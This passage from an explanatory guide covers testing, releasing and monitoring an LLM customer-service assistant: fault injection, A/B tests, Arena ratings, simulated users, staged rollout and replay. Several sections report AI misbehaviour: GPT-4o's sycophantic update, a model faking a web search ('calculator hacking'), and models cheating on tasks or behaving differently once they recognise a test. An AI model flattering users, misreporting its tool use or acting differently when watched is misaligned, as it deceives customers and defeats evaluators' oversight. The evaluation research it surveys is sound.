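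*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that run gpt-oss-120b. Their speeds ranged from 248 to 2,988 tokens a second, and their scores on a programming test ranged from 80.5% to 86.2%. Price does not reliably predict these differences. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most prices were within 5% of the model developer's price, but speeds varied widely and the developer's service was not always the fastest.

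*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that changing only the serving software often moved a model's accuracy by several points. The models still ranked in the same order in 19 of 20 comparisons, so the effect matters most when two models have similar scores. The share of individual answers that changed was often larger than the change in accuracy, because some changes cancelled out in the average. The supplier should run its final tests through the provider, settings and region it will use after release, and repeat them if it switches provider.

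### Injecting faults

The assistant also depends on tools that can fail, such as the account database and the refund software. Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see how a system copes:

1. Run each test conversation several times with everything working, and record the tools' replies.
2. Put a small program between the assistant and its tools. It passes most calls through but returns a chosen fault at a chosen step.
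3. Decide whether the fault lasts for one call, comes and goes, or persists for the rest of the conversation.
4. Compare the results with the fault-free runs. Check separately whether the assistant noticed the fault, changed its plan and completed the task, and whether it left the records correct.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) automates much of this. It replays recorded replies until the agent takes a different path, so a developer can add a repair and rerun the agent against exactly the same fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios, and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong tool reply rather than crashing.

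A good response depends partly on whether trying again can help, a distinction that *ReliabilityBench* (2026) builds into its list of faults. For the supplier's assistant:

| Fault | Good recovery |
|---|---|
| The account lookup times out | Retry once or twice, then tell the customer |
| The refund request times out | Check whether the refund went through before trying again |
| The provider rejects a call because of a rate limit | Wait, then retry at growing intervals |
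| Half the tariff table is missing | Fetch it again, without guessing the missing prices |
| The refund tool is unavailable | Say so and hand the conversation to staff |
| The balance is €400 instead of €40 | Compare it with the last bill and ask staff if they disagree |

If the assistant can't complete the task, an honest message and a handover count as a good recovery, as long as it hasn't promised a refund it couldn't arrange.

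Testers should also state what a fault rate refers to. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies it to each tool step. At a 10% rate per step, a five-step task has a 41% chance of at least one fault.

### How agents cope with broken tools

Explicit errors are easier for agents to detect than believable wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 1,920 trials of 24 tasks and injected one fault into most trials. When a tool returned an error message, the agents treated it as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a believable but wrong value, they did so only 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly, so some of the apparent detections were probably luck.

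Telling two models to check every tool result made no significant difference. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their plans more often, and the two groups recovered about equally often. This comparison covered only three pairs of models, all from 2025 or earlier, so it can't establish a general rule about reasoning.

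Two fault-free runs of the same task reached the same final state only 63.3% of the time, which is the baseline for judging recovery. After a timeout, agents matched the final state of a fault-free run 59.6% of the time. Of the four faults, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. Because fault-free runs vary so much, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

Kraishan also found that wrong values hardly changed the final records, because the agents often only read the values and repeated them. A test that checks only the database would pass an assistant that tells a customer the wrong balance. The supplier should also check the transcript, and have ordinary software reject impossible values before the model sees them.

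Faults that persist do far more damage. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based their mix of faults on problems that developers had reported in 1,774 public projects using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished more than 90% of their runs, so finishing a run is poor evidence of recovery.

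Under injected faults, the model with 120 billion parameters kept no greater share of its normal score than the one with 20 billion. Both come from the same family, so other models may differ. The size of the fall in score is a poor guide to everyday service, because 91% of the faults were permanent. Public reports over-represent such faults, and no agent can get data from a tool that never works. In the Princeton study, by contrast, automatic retries cleared most faults before the agent saw them, and most agents lost little accuracy. The supplier should test both brief and lasting faults, and report the results separately.

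### Retrying without paying twice

Retrying a call is dangerous when the call changes something. Suppose the assistant requests a €40 refund, the refund software pays it, and the confirmation gets lost. If the assistant tries again, the customer may get €80, but if it always treats a missing reply as success, another customer may get nothing.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured this risk by replaying recorded model outputs while crashing the software around them. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, three simple designs each carried out the action more than once in 117 cases. A design with full safeguards did so in none. It gave every action a fixed identifier so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat (engineers call this idempotency), kept a record of each action, and checked what had happened after a crash.

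The identifier prevented duplicates but did not show whether the action had succeeded. When Xu switched off the post-crash check, there were still no duplicates, but all 100 cases in which the crash came after the action remained unresolved. In the refund example, the customer would not be paid twice, but the assistant couldn't tell them whether the money was coming.

The full safeguards cut throughput to about a seventh of the simplest design's. That slowdown would be hard to justify for every database lookup but should be acceptable for refunds, which are rarer and cost more to get wrong. The supplier can test its own refund software by cutting the connection just before and just after each payment, then counting the payments in the accounts.

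Testers should repeat some fault tests at peak load, because retries add traffic when the system can least handle it. If the assistant retries every failed call three times, an outage turns 2 requests a second into 8, twice as many as the server in the load test could finish. Longer waits between retries spread out this load, and a cap on the total number of retries stops them from prolonging the outage.

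## Measuring whether users are satisfied and served

A quick, accurate reply can still leave a customer worse off. Suppose a customer asks an electricity supplier's assistant how to switch to the night tariff. The assistant explains the steps, and the customer switches the same day and leaves a thumbs-up. Three months later the bill has gone up because this customer uses most of their electricity in the daytime. The team testing the assistant therefore has to measure separately whether customers like the answer, whether it solves their problem, and whether they are better off later.

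### Signals and their biases

| Signal | What it mainly measures | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Liking | Few people leave ratings, and they aren't typical |
| Rephrased question | Problem not solved yet | Some customers give up instead of asking again |
| Abandoned chat | Unclear | People also leave when they have their answer |
| Repeat contact within a week | Problem not solved | Misses people who gave up or changed supplier |
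| Handover to staff | Assistant couldn't finish | Some handovers are correct, such as a burning smell |
| Survey the next day | Solved, in the customer's opinion | Many don't reply, and some don't yet know that the refund isn't coming |
| Later bills, payments and complaints | Better off | Slow, and prices or weather also affect them |

Ratings are the easiest signal to collect, but they can badly mislead. Suppose the assistant solves 70% of the day's 20,000 problems. If 2% of customers whose problem was solved leave a thumbs-up and 6% of the others leave a thumbs-down, the supplier gets 280 positive ratings and 360 negative ones, an approval rate of 44%. If the supplier then moves the buttons to where satisfied customers notice them, and their response rate rises to 4% while the other rate stays at 6%, approval rises to 61% without any change in the answers.

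A survey of randomly chosen customers is better, but missing replies can still skew the result. If the supplier asks 1,000 customers, 400 reply and 300 of those say their problem was solved, the rate among replies is 75%. The rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on the 600 who didn't reply. Phoning a random 100 of those 600 would narrow that range a great deal.

Behavioural signals also need careful definitions. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that randomly assigns models to people using agents for their own work. It scores the models on signals such as approval buttons, praise and complaints, and whether the agent carries out a user's corrections. The correction score at first counted only what happened after a user corrected a mistake, so a model that got things right the first time got no credit. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a new definition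 on 30 September that counts every turn Arena can judge. The supplier would make the same mistake if it tracked the share of complaints the assistant resolves but not how many it causes.

### Does a slower reply annoy people?

In one experiment, user ratings were an imperfect measure of answer quality because they also depended on how long people waited for a reply. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people a chatbot built on GPT-4o and fixed the wait for the first word of each reply at 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone. People who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did, although the same model wrote them all. Many took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though long waits made some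 people frustrated or doubtful of its reliability. The delay had little effect on how people used the chatbot.

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found the opposite in spoken conversation. Of 54 participants, 31 preferred the virtual characters that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked those that took 6.5 seconds. Longer delays also made participants less engaged and less willing to talk to the character again. A silence of several seconds is more awkward in speech than in a chat window. These participants could also compare fast and slow characters, whereas each participant in Tan and colleagues' study experienced only one delay.

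Neither study shows how many customers would leave a support chat after a 20-second wait. The people Tan and colleagues recruited to write slogans and give career advice had a reason to stay until the end. The supplier can find out by delaying replies by a few seconds in a small random share of conversations, then comparing abandoned chats and repeat contacts with those in the rest. The supplier shouldn't slow the assistant down to get better ratings, because customers would like the answers more without having any more of their problems solved.

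### Comparing two versions on live customers

If the supplier changes its assistant in March and repeat contacts fall in April, warmer weather may be the reason. To remove this doubt, the supplier can run a controlled comparison, or A/B test, in which it assigns each customer at random to the old or the new version during the same period, so that weather, prices and news affect both groups alike. Both versions must already have passed the earlier tests, because any failure will affect real customers.

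The team chooses one main measure in advance, such as the share of problems solved, and the smallest difference worth detecting. The number of conversations needed in each group is roughly:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the current rate and d is the difference. The factor of 16 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. To detect a rise from 70% to 71%, the supplier needs 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01² = 33,600 conversations in each group. That is 67,200 in total, or about three and a half days of traffic. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would need only 1,344 per group, or about three hours of traffic in total.

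In practice the test should run for longer:

- Weekend customers may differ from weekday ones, so the test should cover at least a full week.
- If "solved" means no repeat contact within seven days, the last conversations need another week before anyone can count them.
- A customer who comes back should get the same version, and the analysis should treat that customer's conversations as related.
- If only 5% of customers get the new version, the same test takes nearly 18 days, because the small group limits the precision.

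As with the pass marks, the team should fix the end date in advance. If it checks the results five times and stops at the first "significant" difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

A live comparison can precisely measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI found in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fullest account, describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The company trained it with several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

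The update then went through the usual checks. The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

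OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's own early assessment was only that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It does show that favourable ratings, offline tests and an A/B test can all miss the same fault. A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, because the test measured what people liked at the time. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction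 heavily. It later said it would also block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good.

The supplier can test for the same fault by writing conversations in which the customer is confidently wrong, for example "I'm sure I don't owe the exit fee", and counting how often the assistant gives in. A few experienced staff should also read conversations from both versions, without knowing which is which, and have the authority to delay a release.

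### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Public preference voting also measures liking. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. On Arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

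R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models can be compared through shared opponents even if they were never matched directly. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The four-point gap between GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra on the maths leaderboard means a win rate of 50.6%, practically a tie.

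Each rating has a confidence interval, and Arena uses these intervals to give every model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. A buyer should look at the range of ranks before the rank itself.

Voters may also prefer an answer for its appearance. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, added answer length, headings, bold text and lists to the rating calculation to separate a model's strength from its style. This corrects only for those features, and a confident wrong answer can still win if the voter doesn't know the subject.

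### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena. The publicly released version gave shorter, plainer answers, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Arena said Meta appeared to have optimised the experimental version for human approval, and Arena changed its rules.

The same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went further. They analysed two million votes and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the month before the Llama 4 release. To show how much luck can raise a company's published score when it publishes only its best one, they entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

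They also objected to unequal access to data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the test prompts, which developers can use for training. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this connection.

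Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as it had capacity for. The two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so chance could explain the difference in their scores. Arena said a simulated gain of 100 points came from an arbitrary assumption. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. It added that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge and 500 fixed questions, so the training result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard.

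Arena is right about the simulation, for which the paper itself gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. But the overlap between intervals doesn't remove the objection to picking the best score. With margins of about 21 points, choosing the higher-scoring of two identical copies adds six points on average, and choosing the highest of 27 adds about 21. That advantage fades with fresh votes, but an advantage from training on Arena's prompts or choosing the variant its voters like best doesn't. Arena considers it good that developers can find their best model this way, but that view is fair only if the model its voters like best is also best for the buyer's customers.

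Arena has since fixed several of the faults. It now limits repeated prompts, removes votes from people with unusual voting patterns, and corrects for a bias towards the left-hand answer in some battles. Arena (2026) marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release, and keeps a public list of retired models. Companies may still test several variants privately and see the results first, so Arena has not adopted the critics' first recommendation, to publish every score.

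Even with these changes, Arena's voters aren't the supplier's customers, and they vote before anyone knows whether the advice worked.

### When people use a model that does well alone

The best evidence that a good model may not help its users comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran an Oxford-led randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

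The researchers assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever it would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. The results were:

| | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right course of action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9 | 56.3 |
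| People using the models | Under 34.5 | Under 44.2 |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7 | 57.3 |

People who used a model chose the right action no more often than the control group. The control group's odds of naming a condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used a model.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely. People then often failed to pick the right suggestion from those they received. In an extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

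Exam questions didn't predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Patients simulated by GPT-4o were little better predictors. Across the scenarios, their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's, and their choice of action was only weakly related. They also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one.

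The models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. The participants were also healthy people reading from a script, and they may describe symptoms differently from people in pain. The study therefore doesn't show how well today's chatbots serve patients, but it is strong evidence against using the model's own score to infer how well they do.

The supplier could run a smaller version in which volunteers get a realistic bill and a problem. Half would use the assistant and half the website, and each would then say what they owe and what they would do next. Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in correct answers would take about 156 people in each group.

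### Where simulated users still help

Simulated customers also make customer-service agents look better than they are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 real people on 165 tasks, then compared these people with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start and seldom objected to mistakes, so agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. The simulators also rated the service more favorably than real people did. On a 100-point index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators.

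The people's ratings were also only weakly related to the results of τ-bench's automatic database check. An agent can leave the right records in the database after a tiresome conversation, or it can refuse a request politely and correctly and still leave the customer content. The supplier therefore needs both measures.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulators underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

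Checking a simulator before use may not reveal its biases. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately made simulated users give kinder feedback to one agent. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of four published sets of checks detected the bias. As with an LLM judge, the supplier should be especially careful if its simulator and assistant use the same model.

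Simulated users are still useful where speed and repetition matter more than realism. The supplier can rerun the same 300 conversations overnight after every change to check whether anything has broken. It can also simulate a report of a burning smell hundreds of times without endangering anyone. Simulators may also help with design. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) describes earlier work in which they detected usability improvements between versions of an interface.

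To find out how far to trust its simulator, the supplier can have volunteers and simulated customers work through the same 100 situations with two versions of the assistant. If both groups prefer the same version and run into the same problems, the supplier can use the simulator to screen small changes between tests with people. If the results differ, the supplier should use it only to look for bugs.

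## Releasing in stages and testing after release

Volunteers and simulated customers can't reproduce a full day of real conversations. Before the supplier switches everyone to a new version of its assistant, it can expose that version to real traffic in stages:

| Stage | Faults it can reveal | Faults it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: the new version answers past messages | Wrong prices, needless refusals and invented facts on real questions | Customers' reactions, new subjects, slow servers |
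| Shadow run: it answers live messages, but customers see only the old version's replies | Slow replies, tool errors, trouble with today's documents | Customers' reactions, mistakes later in a conversation |
| Small share: it serves 5% of customers | Confusion, repeat contacts, refunds that go wrong | Very rare failures, overload |
| Wider release | Overloaded servers and staff, rarer failures | Harms that take months, attacks nobody has tried yet |

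### Replaying past conversations

In a replay, the supplier cuts off a past conversation after one of the customer's messages and has the new version write the next reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, after software had removed identifying details. An LLM judge counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, in the replayed replies. After release, the researchers ran the same judge on real replies to check the forecasts they had made from the replays.

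When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. It was much worse at predicting the exact rates for GPT-5.4. A forecast that assumed no change since the previous model did better in 9 of the 20 categories.

The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was 21 times too low. In this behaviour, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, not to changes in what users asked. The supplier should therefore replay messages through the same servers, instructions and tools that its customers will use.

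Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. An account balance may have changed since the original conversation, and a replayed refund request must not issue a real refund. Recorded tool replies work only until the new version looks up something the original didn't. For coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had a language model generate the missing replies. Another model, trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have extra material such as the original session and code, the figure was 11.6%.

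Each replay also ends after one reply, so it can't show whether a customer would have understood it.

### Why a model seldom recognises replayed traffic as a test

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of many conversations was a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and 99% to 100% of ordinary tests as tests. Typical clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". A replay starts with a real person's words, so it contains few such clues. The 99% figure applies only to the tests in this comparison, since OpenAI says many of its usual tests also come from real traffic.

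Recognising a test matters if the model then behaves differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick test on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

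*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs of treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. Anthropic reported only modest effects for the smaller Sonnet 5.

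Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The line that peralice added also named what the benchmark measured, so peralice's result could have the same explanation.

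Models may inevitably recognize some tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that models probably don't yet do many of the high-stakes tasks that testers worry about, so a model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test. The supplier can replay real reports of a burning smell, but it has few real examples of forged letters. It could add an invented letter to a real conversation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a similar method called LURE, which adds a test prompt to the end of a real session.

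The supplier can check whether the addition is noticeable by having a language model guess which of two conversations is real. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) makes this comparison twice, once with the original session and once with the extended one. If the model judges the extended session to be real much less often than the original, the added part is revealing that the session is a test.

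### Running the new version unseen

In a shadow run, every live message goes to both the old and new versions. The supplier can time the new version at the evening peak and see how it handles current documents and accounts. The supplier has to block the new version from changing records, so the run can't test whether refunds arrive. The supplier also pays to run two models, and the extra traffic may slow both.

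Staff can read only the conversations where the two versions disagree about a price or refund. If that happens in 2% of the day's 20,000 conversations, there are 400 pairs to check. This method misses errors that both versions make. It also becomes less reliable as a conversation goes on, because the customer is answering the old version. If the old version asks for a meter reading and the new one would have asked for a moving date, the customer's next message won't contain the date.

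### Releasing to 5% of customers

With 5% of traffic, the new version handles 1,000 conversations a day. Suppose severe failures double from 1 to 2 per 1,000. Ten days then produce about 20 failures where the supplier expected 10. If failures are independent and the expected number is m, the probability of exactly k failures is:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With m = 10, the probability of 20 or more failures is about 0.3%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But on the first day, the supplier would expect one failure, and would see two or more 26% of the time by chance alone.

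Even ten days may be too short, because the number of failures varies around 20 and the supplier may see only 15. Suppose the supplier raises the alarm at 19 failures, the lowest threshold that chance alone would reach less than 1% of the time. It would then detect a real doubling only 62% of the time. A 20-day trial with an equally strict alarm would detect it about 91% of the time.

These calculations assume that the supplier finds every failure and knows the old rate well. If it finds only half of them, it sees 10 where it expected 5, and chance alone would produce at least 10 about 3% of the time. If its only evidence for the old rate is 10 failures in an equally small comparison group, chance alone would produce a split of 20 to 10, or one even worse for the new version, 5% of the time.

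A live trial is nearly useless for detecting rarer failures. The supplier's limit for missed electrical hazards is 1 in 100,000 conversations. If the rate were double that, 1,000 days of the trial would produce 20 misses instead of 10. Targeted tests on realistic hazard reports, like the 300 in the test plan, produce results much sooner and put nobody in danger.

With a full release, the supplier would collect 10,000 conversations in half a day, but it also needs time to find the failures in them. If staff take a week to notice the doubling, it will have caused seven extra severe failures at 5% of traffic, or 140 at full traffic.

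### Widening the release and going back

The supplier might go from 5% to 20%, then 50%, then everyone. Before each step, it should wait for measures that take time to collect, such as repeat contacts within a week. Some problems appear only at scale. If the new version hands two more conversations per 100 to staff, they will get 20 extra a day in the 5% trial and 400 after full release, which may be more than the call centre can handle.

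The supplier must keep the old model, instructions, document index and software working together so that it can switch back to them. It should check that the model's provider won't retire the old model during the rollout, and that the old version can read any records the new one has written. It should decide in advance what triggers a return, such as a single missed hazard report, and rehearse the switch, which can take time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o.

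Returning to an earlier version doesn't recover money already paid or cancel promises to customers. The supplier should record which version handled each conversation so it can find the people affected.

### Monitoring the live assistant

Staff can read a random sample of 200 conversations every day, which takes nearly seven hours at two minutes each. If 5% of conversations fail, one day's sample measures that rate to within about three percentage points, and a month's to within about half a point. But a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations will appear in the sample only about once every five days. Staff should also read every conversation that mentions a burning smell or a large refund, but use only the random sample to estimate the overall failure rate.

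An LLM judge can grade all 20,000 conversations, but it too detects changes in common failures better than changes in rare ones. The judge described earlier catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. If failures double from 2% to 4%, its daily flags rise from 1,340 to 1,680. If severe failures double from 1 to 2 per 1,000, its daily flags rise from about 1,017 to 1,034, a smaller change than the 30 or so by which the total varies by chance.

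The supplier can set other alarms for changes in what customers write, measured by the mix of topics and languages, message length, or a similarity score like MAUVE. Setting too many alarms makes false alarms frequent. With 50 independent daily alarms, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off falsely on 39% of days.

A provider may change the model or its servers without telling customers, and none of these alarms detects that directly. To detect such a change, the supplier can run the same 300 questions every night, with the same settings and through the connection customers use. It should compare the answers question by question and move some runs to the evening peak. If live failures rise while results on the fixed questions stay the same, the customers or their questions have probably changed. If both get worse, the supplier should first check the model, the servers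 and the documents.

Each incident should also become a permanent test:

1. Save the whole conversation, the tools' replies, and the versions of the model, instructions and documents.
2. Confirm that the test fails on the version that caused the incident.
3. Write several variants, so that a repair can't pass by handling one sentence.
4. Repair the assistant and run the tests repeatedly.
5. Rerun them before every later release.

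These tests need to be repeated because many failures are intermittent. An assistant that still fails in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row, and it takes 29 runs for the chance of passing them all to fall below 5%. The pass rate on these tests is not an estimate of how often the assistant fails in ordinary use, because every test comes from a past failure.

### Privacy and missing conversations

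Support conversations reveal people's addresses, debts and sometimes illnesses. The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act leaves data protection law in force, so a duty to monitor doesn't permit the supplier to read everything. The supplier should remove names and account numbers before staff or a judge sees a conversation, limit who has access, and delete logs after a fixed period. Any test that is kept permanently should use invented personal details.

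Removing names doesn't always make users anonymous. A message about the only dialysis machine in a village identifies its writer, and timestamps can help an outsider work out who a user is.

Privacy rules also limit which conversations a team can measure. Williams and colleagues used only chats from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, and left out temporary chats and business accounts. Suppose 30% of the supplier's customers refuse to let it read their conversations, and the assistant fails 4% of these customers but 2% of the others. The true failure rate is 2.6%, but the supplier would measure 2% from its logs. The OpenAI researchers also had to leave out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. A supplier that had to do the same would learn nothing from its replays about instructions hidden in uploaded letters.

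### What NIST and the AI Act say about monitoring

There is no accepted standard for monitoring models after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 papers for NIST and draws on three workshops. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A supplier that monitors only accuracy and speed would cover only the first two.

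The workshop participants' complaints match the supplier's difficulties. They had no correct answers to check live output against and no agreed thresholds for taking action. Human reviewers struggled to keep up with fast-growing use. One participant said "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and it was also unclear how often to monitor. Rao and colleagues collected these problems but did not test solutions, so their report is useful for finding gaps in a monitoring plan but offers little help in choosing a method.

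The AI Act requires monitoring after release, but only for high-risk systems, which probably don't include the supplier's assistant. Article 72, in the chapter *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The purpose, according to *Recital 155*, is to learn from use and correct problems in time.

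Each provider needs a written monitoring plan. The Commission was due to issue a binding template by February 2026, but the amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The amendment did not postpone Article 72, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the monitoring duty as applying from 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. The duty will probably have little practical effect until the high-risk requirements apply, because the monitoring has to check compliance with those requirements.

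### Deciding whether to release

The supplier should require each new version to meet its limits on severe failures, however well it does on other tests. Suppose the new version solves 74% of problems instead of 70%, which would help 800 more customers a day. It also failed one of the 3,000 unseen refund tests, so the supplier can't yet conclude that it meets the limit on wrong refund promises. A weighted average of all the scores might still favour release, because the 800 extra solved problems would outweigh a few wrong promises, but releasing on that basis would override the limit. The supplier can instead run a larger test on new cases, or release the assistant without refunds and send those requests to staff.

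Once a version meets every hard limit, the supplier can weigh the other results against each other. It might accept replies that take two seconds longer if they solve more problems, or a slightly higher cost if fewer customers have to call back.

The team should also write down what it did not test. It might record that nobody tested photographs of meters, that no Polish speaker graded the Polish replies, that the attackers had 50 attempts per scenario, and that the load test stopped at 5 requests a second. Each entry needs the name of the person who accepted the gap and an event that would lead the team to reconsider that decision. For photographs, that event would be a plan to let customers upload them.
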